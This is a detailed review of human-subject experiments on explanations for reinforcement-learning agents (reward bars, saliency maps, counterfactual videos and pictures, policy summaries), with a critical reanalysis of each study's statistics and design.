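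The researchers also calculated a score that combined accuracy with confidence. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0.2 to 1. A correct answer added that amount to their total and a wrong one subtracted it, and the score was the total after the explanation minus the total before it. Suppose one person starts with two right answers and two wrong ones, all at a confidence of 0.6, for a total of 0. After the explanation, they get three right and one wrong at 0.8, so their total and their score are both 1.6. Another person gets the same three questions right both times, but their confidence in all four answers rises from 0.2 to 1. Their total rises from 0.4 to 2, so they also score 1.6. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether people made better predictions or only became more confident. In this experiment, the tree also had an advantage over the text in the number of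 correct answers.

Trust is even harder to interpret, because a good explanation should lower trust in a faulty agent. Before making any predictions, some participants watched the car crash and others watched it reach a finish line, although the same policy was driving in both videos. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent, but their prediction scores were no lower. None of the four formats significantly affected trust. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that the dangers may not have felt real enough in a simulation.

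This experiment compared complete descriptions of a human-specified policy that fit in a small tree. A large neural network's policy has no such compact and complete description, so the results may not apply to explanations that must omit most of the policy.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of research papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI. They narrowed these down to 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". After reading those, they found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the total. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the number as 126.)

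The true share is probably much higher. The published search terms do not include "user study" or "participants", so the search could have missed any paper whose abstract used only those words. Narrower reviews found many such studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) identified 97 papers with human assessments in five years of nine conferences, and *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 68 user studies of saliency maps alone, in 52 publications. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but point out that even if they had undercounted tenfold, only 7% of papers would have such tests.

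Reviews of smaller collections of papers give higher figures. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. For explainable reinforcement learning, they cite a review by Wells and Bednarz in which 8 of 25 papers had user testing. The sample is small, but it suggests that most papers in this field don't include user tests, though the share that do is well above 0.7%.

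Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many papers only asked participants whether an explanation was "explainable", or compared it with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical or logical errors. Many also recruited students to evaluate tools intended for doctors, pilots or security experts.

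## Do reward bars or saliency maps give people a better picture of an agent?

An experiment at Oregon State University tested reward bars and saliency maps on the same agent and included a group who saw neither. Anderson and colleagues reported it in a 2019 conference paper and a longer 2020 journal article. People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. The experiment suggests what people notice with each explanation, but it does not show that either works better than the other.

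### A tank and four quadrants

Anderson and colleagues built their own game because people watching commercial strategy games often miss the events that researchers want to ask about. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at every decision it has to attack one of the forts, tanks, towns and cities around it, some friendly and some hostile. The agent gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the game ends when it dies. A large fort can earn it more points than a small one but also does more damage, so the choice of target affects how long the tank survives.

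The agent divides its expected reward into six parts, covering damage and destruction separately for enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities. A small neural network estimates each part, and the agent attacks the target with the highest total. It learned over 30,000 games using Sarsa, which updates each estimate from the action the agent actually takes next.

### What the four groups saw

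The 124 participants came from a pool of 208 people who answered a survey at the university. None of them studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. The control group saw only the game, the agent's choice and the result. A second group also saw reward bars, a third also saw saliency maps, and a fourth saw both.

The bars covered all four possible targets, with six bars for each, so people could compare the agent's choice with any foil. For the maps, Anderson and colleagues altered whole objects instead of pixels. Their program removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a large object small, turned a city into a fort, or changed an object's health by 30% in either direction. It then drew the object with a brightness based on

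|Q_c(s′, a) − Q_c(s, a)|

where s′ is the altered state and Q_c is the expected reward of one type. Each kind of alteration had its own map. Unlike a blurred patch or a black square, most of these alterations produce a scene that could occur in the game.

The maps still leave out the direction and absolute size of each change. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, an object that makes a target more attractive can be as bright as one that makes it less attractive. The researchers also divided each brightness by the highest value they had found for that kind of alteration and reward type in 16,855 games. Suppose changing an object's health moves an estimate by at most 2 points, while turning a friend into an enemy can move it by up to 200. A change of 2 on the health map would then look as bright as a change of 200 on the friend-or-enemy map, and a viewer might conclude that both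 matter equally to the agent's estimates.

The groups also received unequal amounts of information. People who saw only maps got one row of them, for the action the agent chose. At the fork, that map left the guard dark because it did not cover the foil. Anyone with bars saw figures for every alternative. The combined group saw all the bars and four rows of maps, so any advantage it had may come partly from the extra maps.

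Each session began with a 20-minute tutorial and three practice decisions. Participants then all went through the same 14 decisions in the same order. At each one, they clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They saw what the agent did and their group's explanation only after answering, so the explanation of one decision could help only with later ones. After the last decision, everyone described how the agent worked.

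### Marking the descriptions

Six researchers, two of whom had designed the agent, developed the marking scheme. A description earned 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets (12.5 points each for size and health). Finer observations earned small bonuses, such as 5 points for noticing that the agent takes future score into account. Most mistakes cost 5 points, but saying that the agent tries to preserve its tank cost 15. Two researchers separately marked a fifth of the answers and agreed 90.2% of the time. One of them then marked the rest. Changing the smaller bonuses and deductions made little difference to how the groups compared.

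Anderson and colleagues report three comparisons of the scores. F is the variation between groups relative to the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect. Anderson and colleagues do not state the group sizes or the gaps in points in this form, but both follow, at least approximately, from the published statistics.

| Comparison | People | F | p | Approximate gap |
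|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations or neither | 30 and 31 | 8.369 | 0.005 | 23 points |
| Bars or no bars | 62 and 62 | 6.454 | 0.012 | 13 points |
| Maps or no maps | 61 and 63 | 3.001 | 0.086 | 9 points |

Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the groups overlap a lot even where the gap is 23 points. The researchers counted p-values below 0.05 as significant, which makes the result for maps only marginal. A common correction for running three tests lowers that threshold to about 0.017, and the first two results still meet it. With five tests, the threshold would be 0.01, and the result for bars would no longer be significant. The researchers ran more than five tests in all, though the others concerned different questions.

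Much of the advantage of bars may also come from a single idea, that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen bars (58% of those with bars) and 10 had not (16% of those without). At 25 points each, these answers would account for roughly 10 of the 13 points in the gap. The idea is correct and important, but the tutorial had told people with bars that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score. The marking scheme therefore gave a quarter of the basic marks for something close to the tutorial's description of the bars.

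### Were the bars better than the maps?

The second row of the table pools the combined group with the bars group, and the third row pools it with the maps group, so the combined group contributes to both results. None of these comparisons directly compares the bars group with the maps group, so a smaller p-value for bars does not show that bars were significantly better than maps.

The published figures do allow an estimate of the missing comparison. Let N, B, M and E be the average scores of the control, bars, maps and combined groups. If the groups are about the same size, the gap for bars minus the gap for maps is

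[½(B + E) − ½(N + M)] − [½(M + E) − ½(N + B)] = B − M

The bars group probably scored about 13 − 9 = 4 points more than the maps group on average. The standard error is nearly 8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from an 11-point advantage for maps to a 19-point advantage for bars. If the true difference were 4 points, a study would need around 800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

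Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both explanations to score significantly higher than the control group, but they did not test whether both together were significantly better than bars alone. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) looked back on this and later studies in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, and "no clear winner" fairly describes the comparison between bars and maps.

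### A penalty the finished agent would not pay

The descriptions differ more clearly in what people noticed. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Yet the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other target. Anderson and colleagues call this prediction the agent's "paranoia". All eight people who pointed it out had seen reward bars.

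The cause was Sarsa, which counts the results of the random actions an agent takes while it learns. In this game, a random action may hit a friend, and Sarsa includes the penalties for these accidents in its estimates for the actions that came before them. The agent stops acting at random once training ends, but the estimates still include those penalties.

An example with invented penalties shows how the error grows. Suppose that hitting a friend loses the agent 100 points, half the objects on every map are friends, and the agent acts at random 10% of the time, as it did at the end of training. It then hits a friend by accident in 5% of its decisions, losing an average of 5 points per decision. If the tank will survive for just one more decision after the present attack, the estimate for harming friends includes 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 points of such accidents. If it will survive for four more, the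 estimate includes 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656), or about 15.5 points. The longer the tank is expected to survive, the more imaginary accidents the estimate includes, so an action that keeps the tank alive can look worse than one that gets it destroyed.

The participant who wrote the highest-scoring description was in the combined group and worked out much of this. According to that participant, the agent weighted possible harm to its allies so heavily that it had come to place a positive value on its own destruction. The bars made this possible because they showed the penalty separately. The total would have hidden the penalty, and a saliency map could at most have shown that some objects affected it.

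This is good evidence that bars can reveal an error in an agent's expectations. If seeing bars made no difference, all eight people who mentioned the exaggerated penalty would have come from the groups with bars only about 0.3% of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the researchers picked this observation from 18 codes after seeing the answers. The fact that the result has an obvious explanation is more convincing. Still, only 8 of the 62 people with bars mentioned the penalty, so most either missed it or did not think it worth writing down.

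People with maps seemed better at noticing that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, often making what the researchers call "suicide" missions. Ten of the 15 people who described this had seen maps, but a split at least that favourable to maps would occur by chance about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence. People could also have noticed the change by watching the game. If the example above is right, the exaggerated penalty may have contributed to these missions, in which case people with bars and people with maps were noticing different signs of the same fault.

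### Fourteen predictions

No group was consistently better at predicting what the agent would do, which a good description of the agent should help people do. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next. At decision 5, where there was only one enemy, almost everyone was right. At decisions 10 and 12, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Either the bars group or the combined group was the most accurate at five decisions, and the maps group was also the most accurate at five. The control group beat all the others at several decisions.

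Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group improved with practice. Everyone saw the decisions in the same order, so harder decisions late in the session could have hidden some learning. But if the explanations had taught people something useful for prediction, the groups that saw them should have gradually pulled ahead of the control group, and they did not.

Decision 4 is the best case for reward bars. An enemy tank threatened a friendly city, but the agent ignored it and attacked another enemy. Most people expected the agent to attack the tank, because the tank had little health or was the greatest danger to a friend. They had also just seen it attack a tank at decision 3, where the tank was the only enemy. None of the agent's six reward types is for damaging or destroying a tank, which probably explains why it attacked tanks only when there was no other enemy. People could have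 learned this from the bars for decision 3. One participant with bars reasoned that destroying a fort would earn more than destroying a tank.

The published figures for this decision conflict. The conference paper reports that 77% of participants were wrong and 19 were right, but 19 right out of 124 would mean 85% were wrong. The journal version repeats both figures and adds that 68% of those who were right had seen bars. If 77% were wrong, about 28 people were right, and 19 is 68% of 28, so 19 may be the number of correct answers from people who saw bars. But 19 correct answers among the 62 people in that condition is 31%, and Anderson and colleagues also state that every group scored 25% or less. If the total really was 19, about 13 of them had seen bars, and the 77% figure is incorrect.

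Bars appear to have roughly doubled the success rate under both readings. Either 21% or 31% of people with bars were right, compared with 10% or 15% of those without. However, the researchers do not report a test of the difference, and most people with bars were still wrong. The same pattern appeared at decisions 3 and 7, the only other decisions with enemy tanks.

At decision 6, explanations seem to have made participants less accurate. The agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. The control group was the most accurate and the combined group the least, as at decisions 9 and 11. A control participant who was right said that the target had the lowest health of all the enemies. Someone in the combined group reached the wrong answer by reasoning that the agent considers its own health first, then whether an object is a friend or an enemy, and that it attacks enemies with more health.

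The marking scheme for descriptions would have favoured the wrong answer. A description earned 12.5 points for saying that the agent prefers healthy targets and lost 5 for saying that it goes after weak ones. The scheme's four main ideas were principles that the designers wanted the agent to follow, but at decision 6 the agent did not follow the one about healthy targets. A description could therefore score highly by matching the designers' intentions and still lead to a wrong prediction. This may partly explain why the combined group did best at describing the agent but not at predicting it.

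At Decision 10, the agent faced three large enemy forts and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. None of the 32 participants in the bars group predicted this. If they had all guessed at random among the four quadrants, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 10,000, so they were probably following a shared but mistaken rule. One participant expected the agent to attack the fort with the lowest health.

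Some people in the combined group did get decision 10 right. One of them reasoned that the agent would consider its own health and choose a target that offered enough benefit while keeping the tank alive. In the conference paper, Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign that people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. They call the agent's health "key" there, but in the journal version they write only that it might have been. The more cautious wording is better, because even the combined group did no better than guessing. The successful participant's reason is also close to the idea that the agent preserves its tank, which counts as a serious misconception in the marking scheme. People can therefore predict a decision correctly while misunderstanding the agent.

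Marking each prediction as right or wrong also discards information. If two forts have almost the same Q-value, a person who picks the second-best has understood more than one who expects the agent to attack a friendly city, but both score zero. Panda, Das and colleagues (2024), who include two of the Oregon State researchers, examine how to measure such predictions.

### Looking at the bars instead of the game

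Participants' written reasons show that people with bars often predicted the agent's action by first imagining what the bars would look like. On average, the bars group imagined an explanation in this way at 3.5 of the 14 decisions, the combined group at 3.3 and the maps group at 1.0 (p = 0.00005). In the combined group, 91% of these imagined explanations involved only the bars, and only two people imagined both bars and maps.

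This is a reasonable way to predict an agent that chooses the highest total, but the bars group referred to the current state of the game at fewer decisions, 9.1 on average, compared with 11.6 for the control group and 11.2 for the maps group. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people with bars may have spent too much of their limited time looking at them, but the researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not check this.

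The maps group gave reasons very similar to those of the control group, perhaps because its members took little from the maps. The written reasons may also underestimate how much people used the maps. Someone could have learned from the maps that size and health matter and then mentioned a fort's size and low health, and the researchers would have counted that answer as a reference to the game rather than the maps.

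### The cost in time and effort

After the main task, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. People who had seen bars reported significantly higher mental demand than people who had seen only maps (p = 0.007), with averages about half a standard deviation apart (Hedges' g = 0.54). But the people who had seen bars included the group that saw both bars and maps, so some of the extra demand may have come from having two kinds of explanation to read, including four rows of maps.

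Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each of the others. People in the combined group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in total for the other three groups. The combined group had 30 of the 124 participants, so its members ran out of time about five times as often per decision as the other participants.

The combined group also took longer than the other groups' times would predict. Anderson and colleagues added the extra time that the bars group and the maps group each took to the control group's average time, and the combined group exceeded this total at every decision. However, the total allows for only one row of maps and the combined group had four, so the excess may not mean that switching between bars and maps takes additional effort. In the journal version, they acknowledge this and treat the total as a lower bound.

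Because of the time limit, a person who fails to predict decision 6 after seeing both explanations may have been misled by them or may not have finished reading them. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for an explanation when they want one. At decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least 75% of the control group predicted the agent's action correctly, so most people did not need help there. But people who are confident and wrong, as many were at decision 4, have little reason to ask.

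### Beyond one small game

The experiment kept the number of possible actions small so that everyone would consider the same decisions. Even so, with four possible targets and six types of reward, people who saw reward bars had 24 to read. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10²⁶ possible actions in the strategy game StarCraft II. Nobody could read a set of bars for each one, so a program would have to choose a few alternatives to compare with the agent's action, and what people learned would depend on which ones it chose.

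About half the participants studied engineering, and 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, so they were not typical of the public. People with this gaming experience tended to write better descriptions in the control group (a correlation of 0.44) and, less strongly, in the maps group (0.31). The correlation was close to zero in the bars group and slightly negative in the combined group. Bars may have given inexperienced players some of what experienced players already knew. If so, bars could help the general public more than they helped these participants. But the correlations are imprecise because each group had only about 30 people. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) later studied 69 participants to find out which people explanations fail to help, and in what situations.

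A smaller weakness is that the researchers assigned explanations to sessions rather than to individuals. They ran 55 sessions with up to six people in each, and everyone in a session saw the same kind of explanation. If one tutorial went especially well, it would have raised several people's scores at once. The published tests treat individuals as independent, so the p-values may be somewhat too small.

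Some later evidence favours bars. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) added reward bars to summaries of an agent's behaviour and found that they contributed substantially to people's understanding. An earlier study had added saliency maps to the same kind of summary and found little benefit. The 2022 paper suggests that bars may do better because the agent learns their values during training, whereas saliency maps are computed afterwards and may not represent the agent faithfully. But the two results come from separate studies, so they are not a controlled comparison of bars and maps. Values learned in training can also be wrong about the future. The Oregon State agent's bars accurately showed what it had learned to expect, which included accidents that it would no longer cause.

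## Which explanations reveal an agent's goal or a flawed agent?

Everyone in the tank experiment studied the same agent, so it didn't test whether an explanation helps people tell agents apart. A developer may need to do this to check that training produced the agent they intended. Towers and colleagues tested this with four agents that play Ms. Pacman, and a consequence-based explanation did best by a wide margin. People who used saliency maps did no better than guessing. The maps are more useful when the fault is in what the agent responds to.

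### Four agents in one maze

The first agent earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned a point for each energy pill or edible ghost it ate. The third earned half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

Towers and colleagues took 20 moments from the agents' games and explained what each of the four agents would do at each one. Every screen appeared with all four goals, so it was hard to tell an agent's goal from the screen alone. The researchers recruited 100 people online, and each person answered four questions with each of four explanations.

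The first explanation, the Dataset Similarity Explanation, was a video of what the agent did after a similar observation. The second used temporal reward decomposition to give a chart and a written summary of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence naming the agent's next action, and the fourth was a SARFA saliency map.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
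|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

People who guessed would get 25% of answers right on average, and about 5 in 100 of them would get at least three right. Only the video produced results clearly above both figures.

The 34.9% for expected rewards is too high to be due to chance, but most of the advantage came from one goal. Participants identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and the other three about 30% of the time on average. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus signs could pick it out. The agent whose goal was to survive should have been nearly as easy to identify, since its expected reward was about half a point at every step while alive, but few participants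 seem to have connected this reward with survival.

People who saw the sentence naming the next action also did well on one goal, correctly identifying the surviving agent's goal 46.5% of the time. However, they chose "survive" for 36% of their answers across all agents, so much of this apparent success came from a preference for that answer. Their accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 23%.

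Accuracy with the video varied too, from 69.3% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts to 40.5% for the one that ate dots. When the dot-eating agent was the right answer, 46 people chose pills and ghosts and 41 chose dots. The two strategies overlap because an agent clearing the maze of dots will also run into energy pills, and a short clip may show this.

With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people think matter for a given goal differ from those that matter to a neural network, so people consistently read the maps as evidence for the wrong goal. The evidence for this is weak, because if the maps were uninformative and all four answers were equally popular, the most common answer would still be wrong for all four agents about a third of the time. A simpler explanation is that people couldn't work out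 the goal from the maps. SARFA highlights whatever affects the next action, and a nearby ghost probably affects it for most of these agents.

Some participants may also have scored low because they rushed. The survey had no attention checks after the opening questions, and people who took longer tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.325). Towers and colleagues would add such checks in a future survey. They would also describe the explanations more clearly, since several participants said they were confused.

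### Was it the video or what the video showed?

The two best explanations concern the agent's future, while the other two concern its next action. But the best one was also the only video, so the study doesn't show whether it did best because of its content or its medium.

A random clip of the same agent would have been a useful control. If people identified the goal just as well from that clip, the video would be helping because it shows the agent acting, and searching for a similar moment would add nothing. A developer who only wants to know the goal could then watch the agent play.

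Research on policy summaries comes close to this control because it compares videos of different moments. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues recruited 133 people to study three Pacman agents. One learned from the ordinary game score, one earned points only for power pills (also called energy pills), and one received an extra penalty of 100 for being eaten.

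About half the participants saw clips of five randomly chosen moments from each agent's play. The others saw five moments chosen by a program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks states where the best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best and skips any that resemble one it has already picked. At the fork, the difference is 1.22. When two moves lead to the same place, the difference is zero, so the program would not pick that state. Some participants in each group also saw saliency maps, laid over the video in green.

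Participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right choices and losing them for wrong ones. Their average scores were:

| | Random moments | Selected moments |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Video with saliency maps | 0.73 | 2.55 |

Showing selected rather than random moments raised the score significantly with or without saliency maps, while adding the maps did not raise it for either kind of moment. Without maps, the selected moments also helped people choose the better player from a pair of agents, with 2.1 of 3 comparisons correct against 1.63 for random moments (p = 0.014). So a video isn't enough by itself, because people learn much more from some moments than from others.

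People may still have learned something from the maps that the first task didn't measure. When participants described the agents' strategies in writing, those who saw selected moments with maps scored 2.13, compared with 1.50 for those who saw them without maps, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.088). Most of the difference came from people noticing that the agents responded mainly to the area around Pacman. The selected moments helped people name the agents' goals. This is roughly what one would expect, since a map concerns the agent's input and a video shows where its actions lead.

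Many people made little use of the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting. In pilot studies, the highlights were spread widely when an agent had not yet learned which information was important, but some people thought such an agent was good because it seemed to be considering more information.

### Reward bars and still pictures

Septon, Huber and colleagues tried reward bars instead of saliency maps in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They ran one study with 127 people using a driving game and another with 159 people using Pacman. The driving agents earned different amounts for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

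People who saw bars with a still picture of each moment did significantly better in both games than people who watched videos without bars, and the result was especially clear in Pacman (p < 0.001). The people with bars saw still pictures because the bars took time to read. Their better results suggest that moving images were not the main reason for the video's success in the study by Towers and colleagues.

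Selecting important moments with HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pacman when there were no bars, but not in the driving game. Once people had bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall. It may have mattered for agents with two similar preferences. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and these were the success rates:

| | Random moments | Selected moments |
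|---|---|---|
| Video | 18% | 26% |
| Still picture with reward bars | 44% | 55% |

The margins of error for the two groups with bars overlap, so this is only a hint that the two explanations work better together.

The task suited reward bars very well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to compare two named rewards, and the bars showed a number for each. The fit was even closer in the Pacman study, where the researchers decided what each agent preferred by watching its Q-values and actions over several games. Participants with bars therefore saw the same kind of numbers that had helped determine the correct answers.

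This also explains why expected rewards helped so much here and so little in the study by Towers and colleagues. Their chart showed the size and timing of future rewards, but not what the agent would earn them for. Reward bars might have made their question too easy, because an agent that earns points only for dots would have a single bar labelled "dots".

### Showing the action the agent did not take

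Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, compared reward bars with COViz, a consequence-based explanation that includes a foil. COViz runs the driving game forward twice from the same state. The agent takes its preferred action in one run, while in the other the program forces it to take its second-best action and then lets it follow its policy again. The viewer sees both futures in one seven-step video, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been.

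COViz needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but no labels. Its main weakness is that it forces only one action. A car that moves left can often move straight back, leaving two nearly identical paths. Amitai and colleagues found that this often happened when they chose moments by the difference in Q-values, so they used another measure of a moment's importance:

|V(last state of the actual path) − V(last state of the alternative path)|

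V is the agent's estimate of the return from a state onwards. A measure based on V suits a driving game with no destination, but it ignores what the agent earns or loses along the way. At the fork, both paths have ended after seven steps and there is nothing left to earn, so the measure gives zero and the program would skip a decision that someone might want explained.

Amitai and colleagues ran two studies in which people judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized. In the first, 115 participants each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 participants saw all three types that explained individual decisions.

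| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | not included |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with reward bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies, while the two did not differ significantly from each other. The improvement was greatest for an agent whose two favourite behaviours were hard to separate. A car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane, so a viewer who sees it do so can't tell whether changing lanes or being in the right-hand lane earned the reward, but reward bars separate the two.

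Part of the improvement may have come from the extra reward bars. People who saw only bars were shown them just for the action the agent chose, while the combined version also included bars for the alternative. A fairer test would have shown both groups the same bars and added the video for only one.

It is also unclear how well either explanation worked alone. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random, but their example question asks people to choose between two rewards, so guessing would give 50%. Their description would make sense if participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in the earlier reward-bar study, which would lower the score expected from guessing. They report that the combination beat the plain video summary, but not whether COViz alone did.

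### Altering the picture until the action changes

A feature-based explanation can also include a foil. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, alter the agent's screen so that the agent should choose a different action. In one example, Pacman takes a detour instead of the shortest route to a pill. When the ghost is removed from the screen, the agent takes the shortest route, so it was probably avoiding the ghost, although someone watching might have thought it had failed to find that route.

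To make these pictures, the method sorts recorded screens into groups by the action the agent chose. It then trains one network, the generator, to turn a screen from one group into one that belongs in another. A second network estimates whether each result looks like a real screen and which action the agent would choose in response. The generator must also turn the altered screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

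The second network only approximates the agent's choices, so the altered picture may not make the agent take the intended action. Huber and colleagues checked by giving the pictures to the agents. For the three Pacman agents, 46% to 59% of the pictures produced the intended action, so about half the explanations were false. For two Space Invaders agents, the figures were 53% and 70%. An earlier method by Olson and colleagues succeeded only 17% to 28% of the time, which is not much better than picking one of the five or six actions at random.

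The user study had three Pacman agents, one rewarded for the ordinary score, one for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and picked the object they thought mattered most to its strategy. One group saw only these moments, while the other two groups could also move a slider that turned each screen into an altered version, made by the new method for one group and the older method for the other.

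People who used the new method identified an average of 1.65 of the three agents' strategies, compared with 0.80 in the control group (p = 0.001). That is a large improvement, but the groups may not have been equally attentive. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded anyone using the new method who never looked at an altered picture, which left 23. They kept all 30 people in the control group, who had no altered pictures to look at.

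People with the older method scored 1.18, better than the control group. Huber and colleagues had expected the method's pictures to mislead people, because so few of them changed the agent's action as intended. They had planned to test only whether this group would do worse than the control group, so the result needs confirming. If it is real, people may learn from which objects the program changes, even when the altered picture doesn't produce the intended action.

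A better understanding of the agents' strategies did not help people choose the right agent for a job. Participants had to say which of two agents would score more points and which would survive longer, and no group did significantly better than another. This task also requires knowledge of the game. Many people assume an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts. A developer who has correctly identified an agent's goal may still choose the wrong agent for release.

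### A fault that the agent's play does not show

Olson and colleagues had used altered pictures for a simpler purpose, to find a Space Invaders agent that could not see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. The pictures helped people tell this agent from a normal one. The program that altered the pictures often changed other objects to make the agent choose a new action but left the cannon alone, since moving an object the agent cannot see would not change its choice.

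The strongest evidence for saliency maps comes from a similar test, the hint-pixel experiment by Greydanus and colleagues. Agents given useful hints and agents given random ones both played well, so the flaw could not be seen in their play, but the saliency maps highlighted the hints for the agents that relied on them. The maps also helped non-experts detect these agents.

In the test by Towers and colleagues, the agents had different goals but probably responded to many of the same objects, so the videos differed more clearly than the maps. By contrast, the agents with useful and useless hints behaved alike but responded to different parts of the screen, so their maps differed more clearly.

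We can produce the same contrast at the fork by training two agents with an arrow painted on the floor that always points to the better path. One agent learns to follow the arrow and the other learns to respond to the guard. Both turn right, and a video of either shows a safe walk down the long corridor. A saliency map could mark the arrow for the first agent and the guard for the second. The difference matters because the first agent may walk into the guard once somebody paints over the arrow.

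Hint pixels are an easy case, though, because they sat in a separate part of the screen and had no legitimate use. A bright patch there had only one sensible meaning, while one on the ball in Pong could mean many things. The researchers also knew what they had planted. Once somebody suspects that an agent depends on hints, they can test this more directly by removing the hints and seeing whether it plays worse, so the map is most useful before anyone has thought to check.

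### Do people know when they are right?

Participants in the study by Towers and colleagues were confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers with the saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were right. They were this confident about 220 answers with the sentence naming the next action, and 28% of those were right. Confidence predicted accuracy better with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones, excluding five answers in the lowest confidence category.

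Ratings of the explanations were no more reliable. People felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, but they identified the goal far less often with the sentence. They rated the chart of expected rewards lowest, even though they were second most accurate with it. The chart was the most technical of the four explanations, so its rating may have reflected how hard it was to read.

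In the first study by Amitai and colleagues, the plain video summary had the lowest accuracy but the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In their second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the least accurate explanation, COViz, first, and 26 ranked the most accurate, the combination, last. One participant found the combination "too confusing", and the researchers suggest that it demanded too much attention.

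Towers and colleagues state that the reward-bar study by Septon and colleagues and the GANterfactual-RL study also found poor performance despite high confidence, and little or no correlation between people's ratings and their accuracy. The original papers support only part of this. Septon and colleagues found that reward bars significantly improved performance. Average confidence in their study was above the middle of the scale and differed little between explanations, but Septon and colleagues do not report whether more confident people were more accurate. Towers and colleagues also describe the reward-bar task as choosing the better of two agents, but participants compared two rewards for one agent.

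In the GANterfactual-RL study, Huber and colleagues report how satisfied people were with the explanations, not how confident they were in their answers. The altered pictures improved understanding without increasing satisfaction, and people who saw the older method's pictures were significantly less satisfied than people who saw none. Both papers therefore support the narrower claim that ratings can fail to identify the more effective explanation. These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether an individual's confidence predicts their accuracy.

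Pierson, first author of *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024), also studied this question in a university thesis, *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*. Pierson found that new explanations built from data collected for the study led to more correct answers about the agents and their strategies, and that the most helpful explanation depended on the context. People's trust in their assessments did not directly correlate with their performance. Pierson recommends measuring trust and effectiveness separately.

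## Which explanations help people predict the next action?

In the tank experiment, neither reward bars nor saliency maps consistently improved people's predictions of the agent's next target. Two other teams got better results by describing in words what an action leads to. But their explanations differed from the alternatives in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

### From an action to the goal

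*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) explains an agent's actions with a graph of causes and effects. The nodes are state variables, and each arrow is labelled with an action. An arrow means that the first variable affects the second when the agent takes that action. The variables with no arrows leading out of them earn the agent its reward, and the method treats them as the agent's goals.

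The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II with nine variables and four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers and attack. Building a depot affects how many soldiers the agent can train, and soldiers who attack destroy enemy units and buildings. To explain why the agent built a depot, a program follows this chain from the action to the goal. If a chain is long, the program keeps only the two ends.

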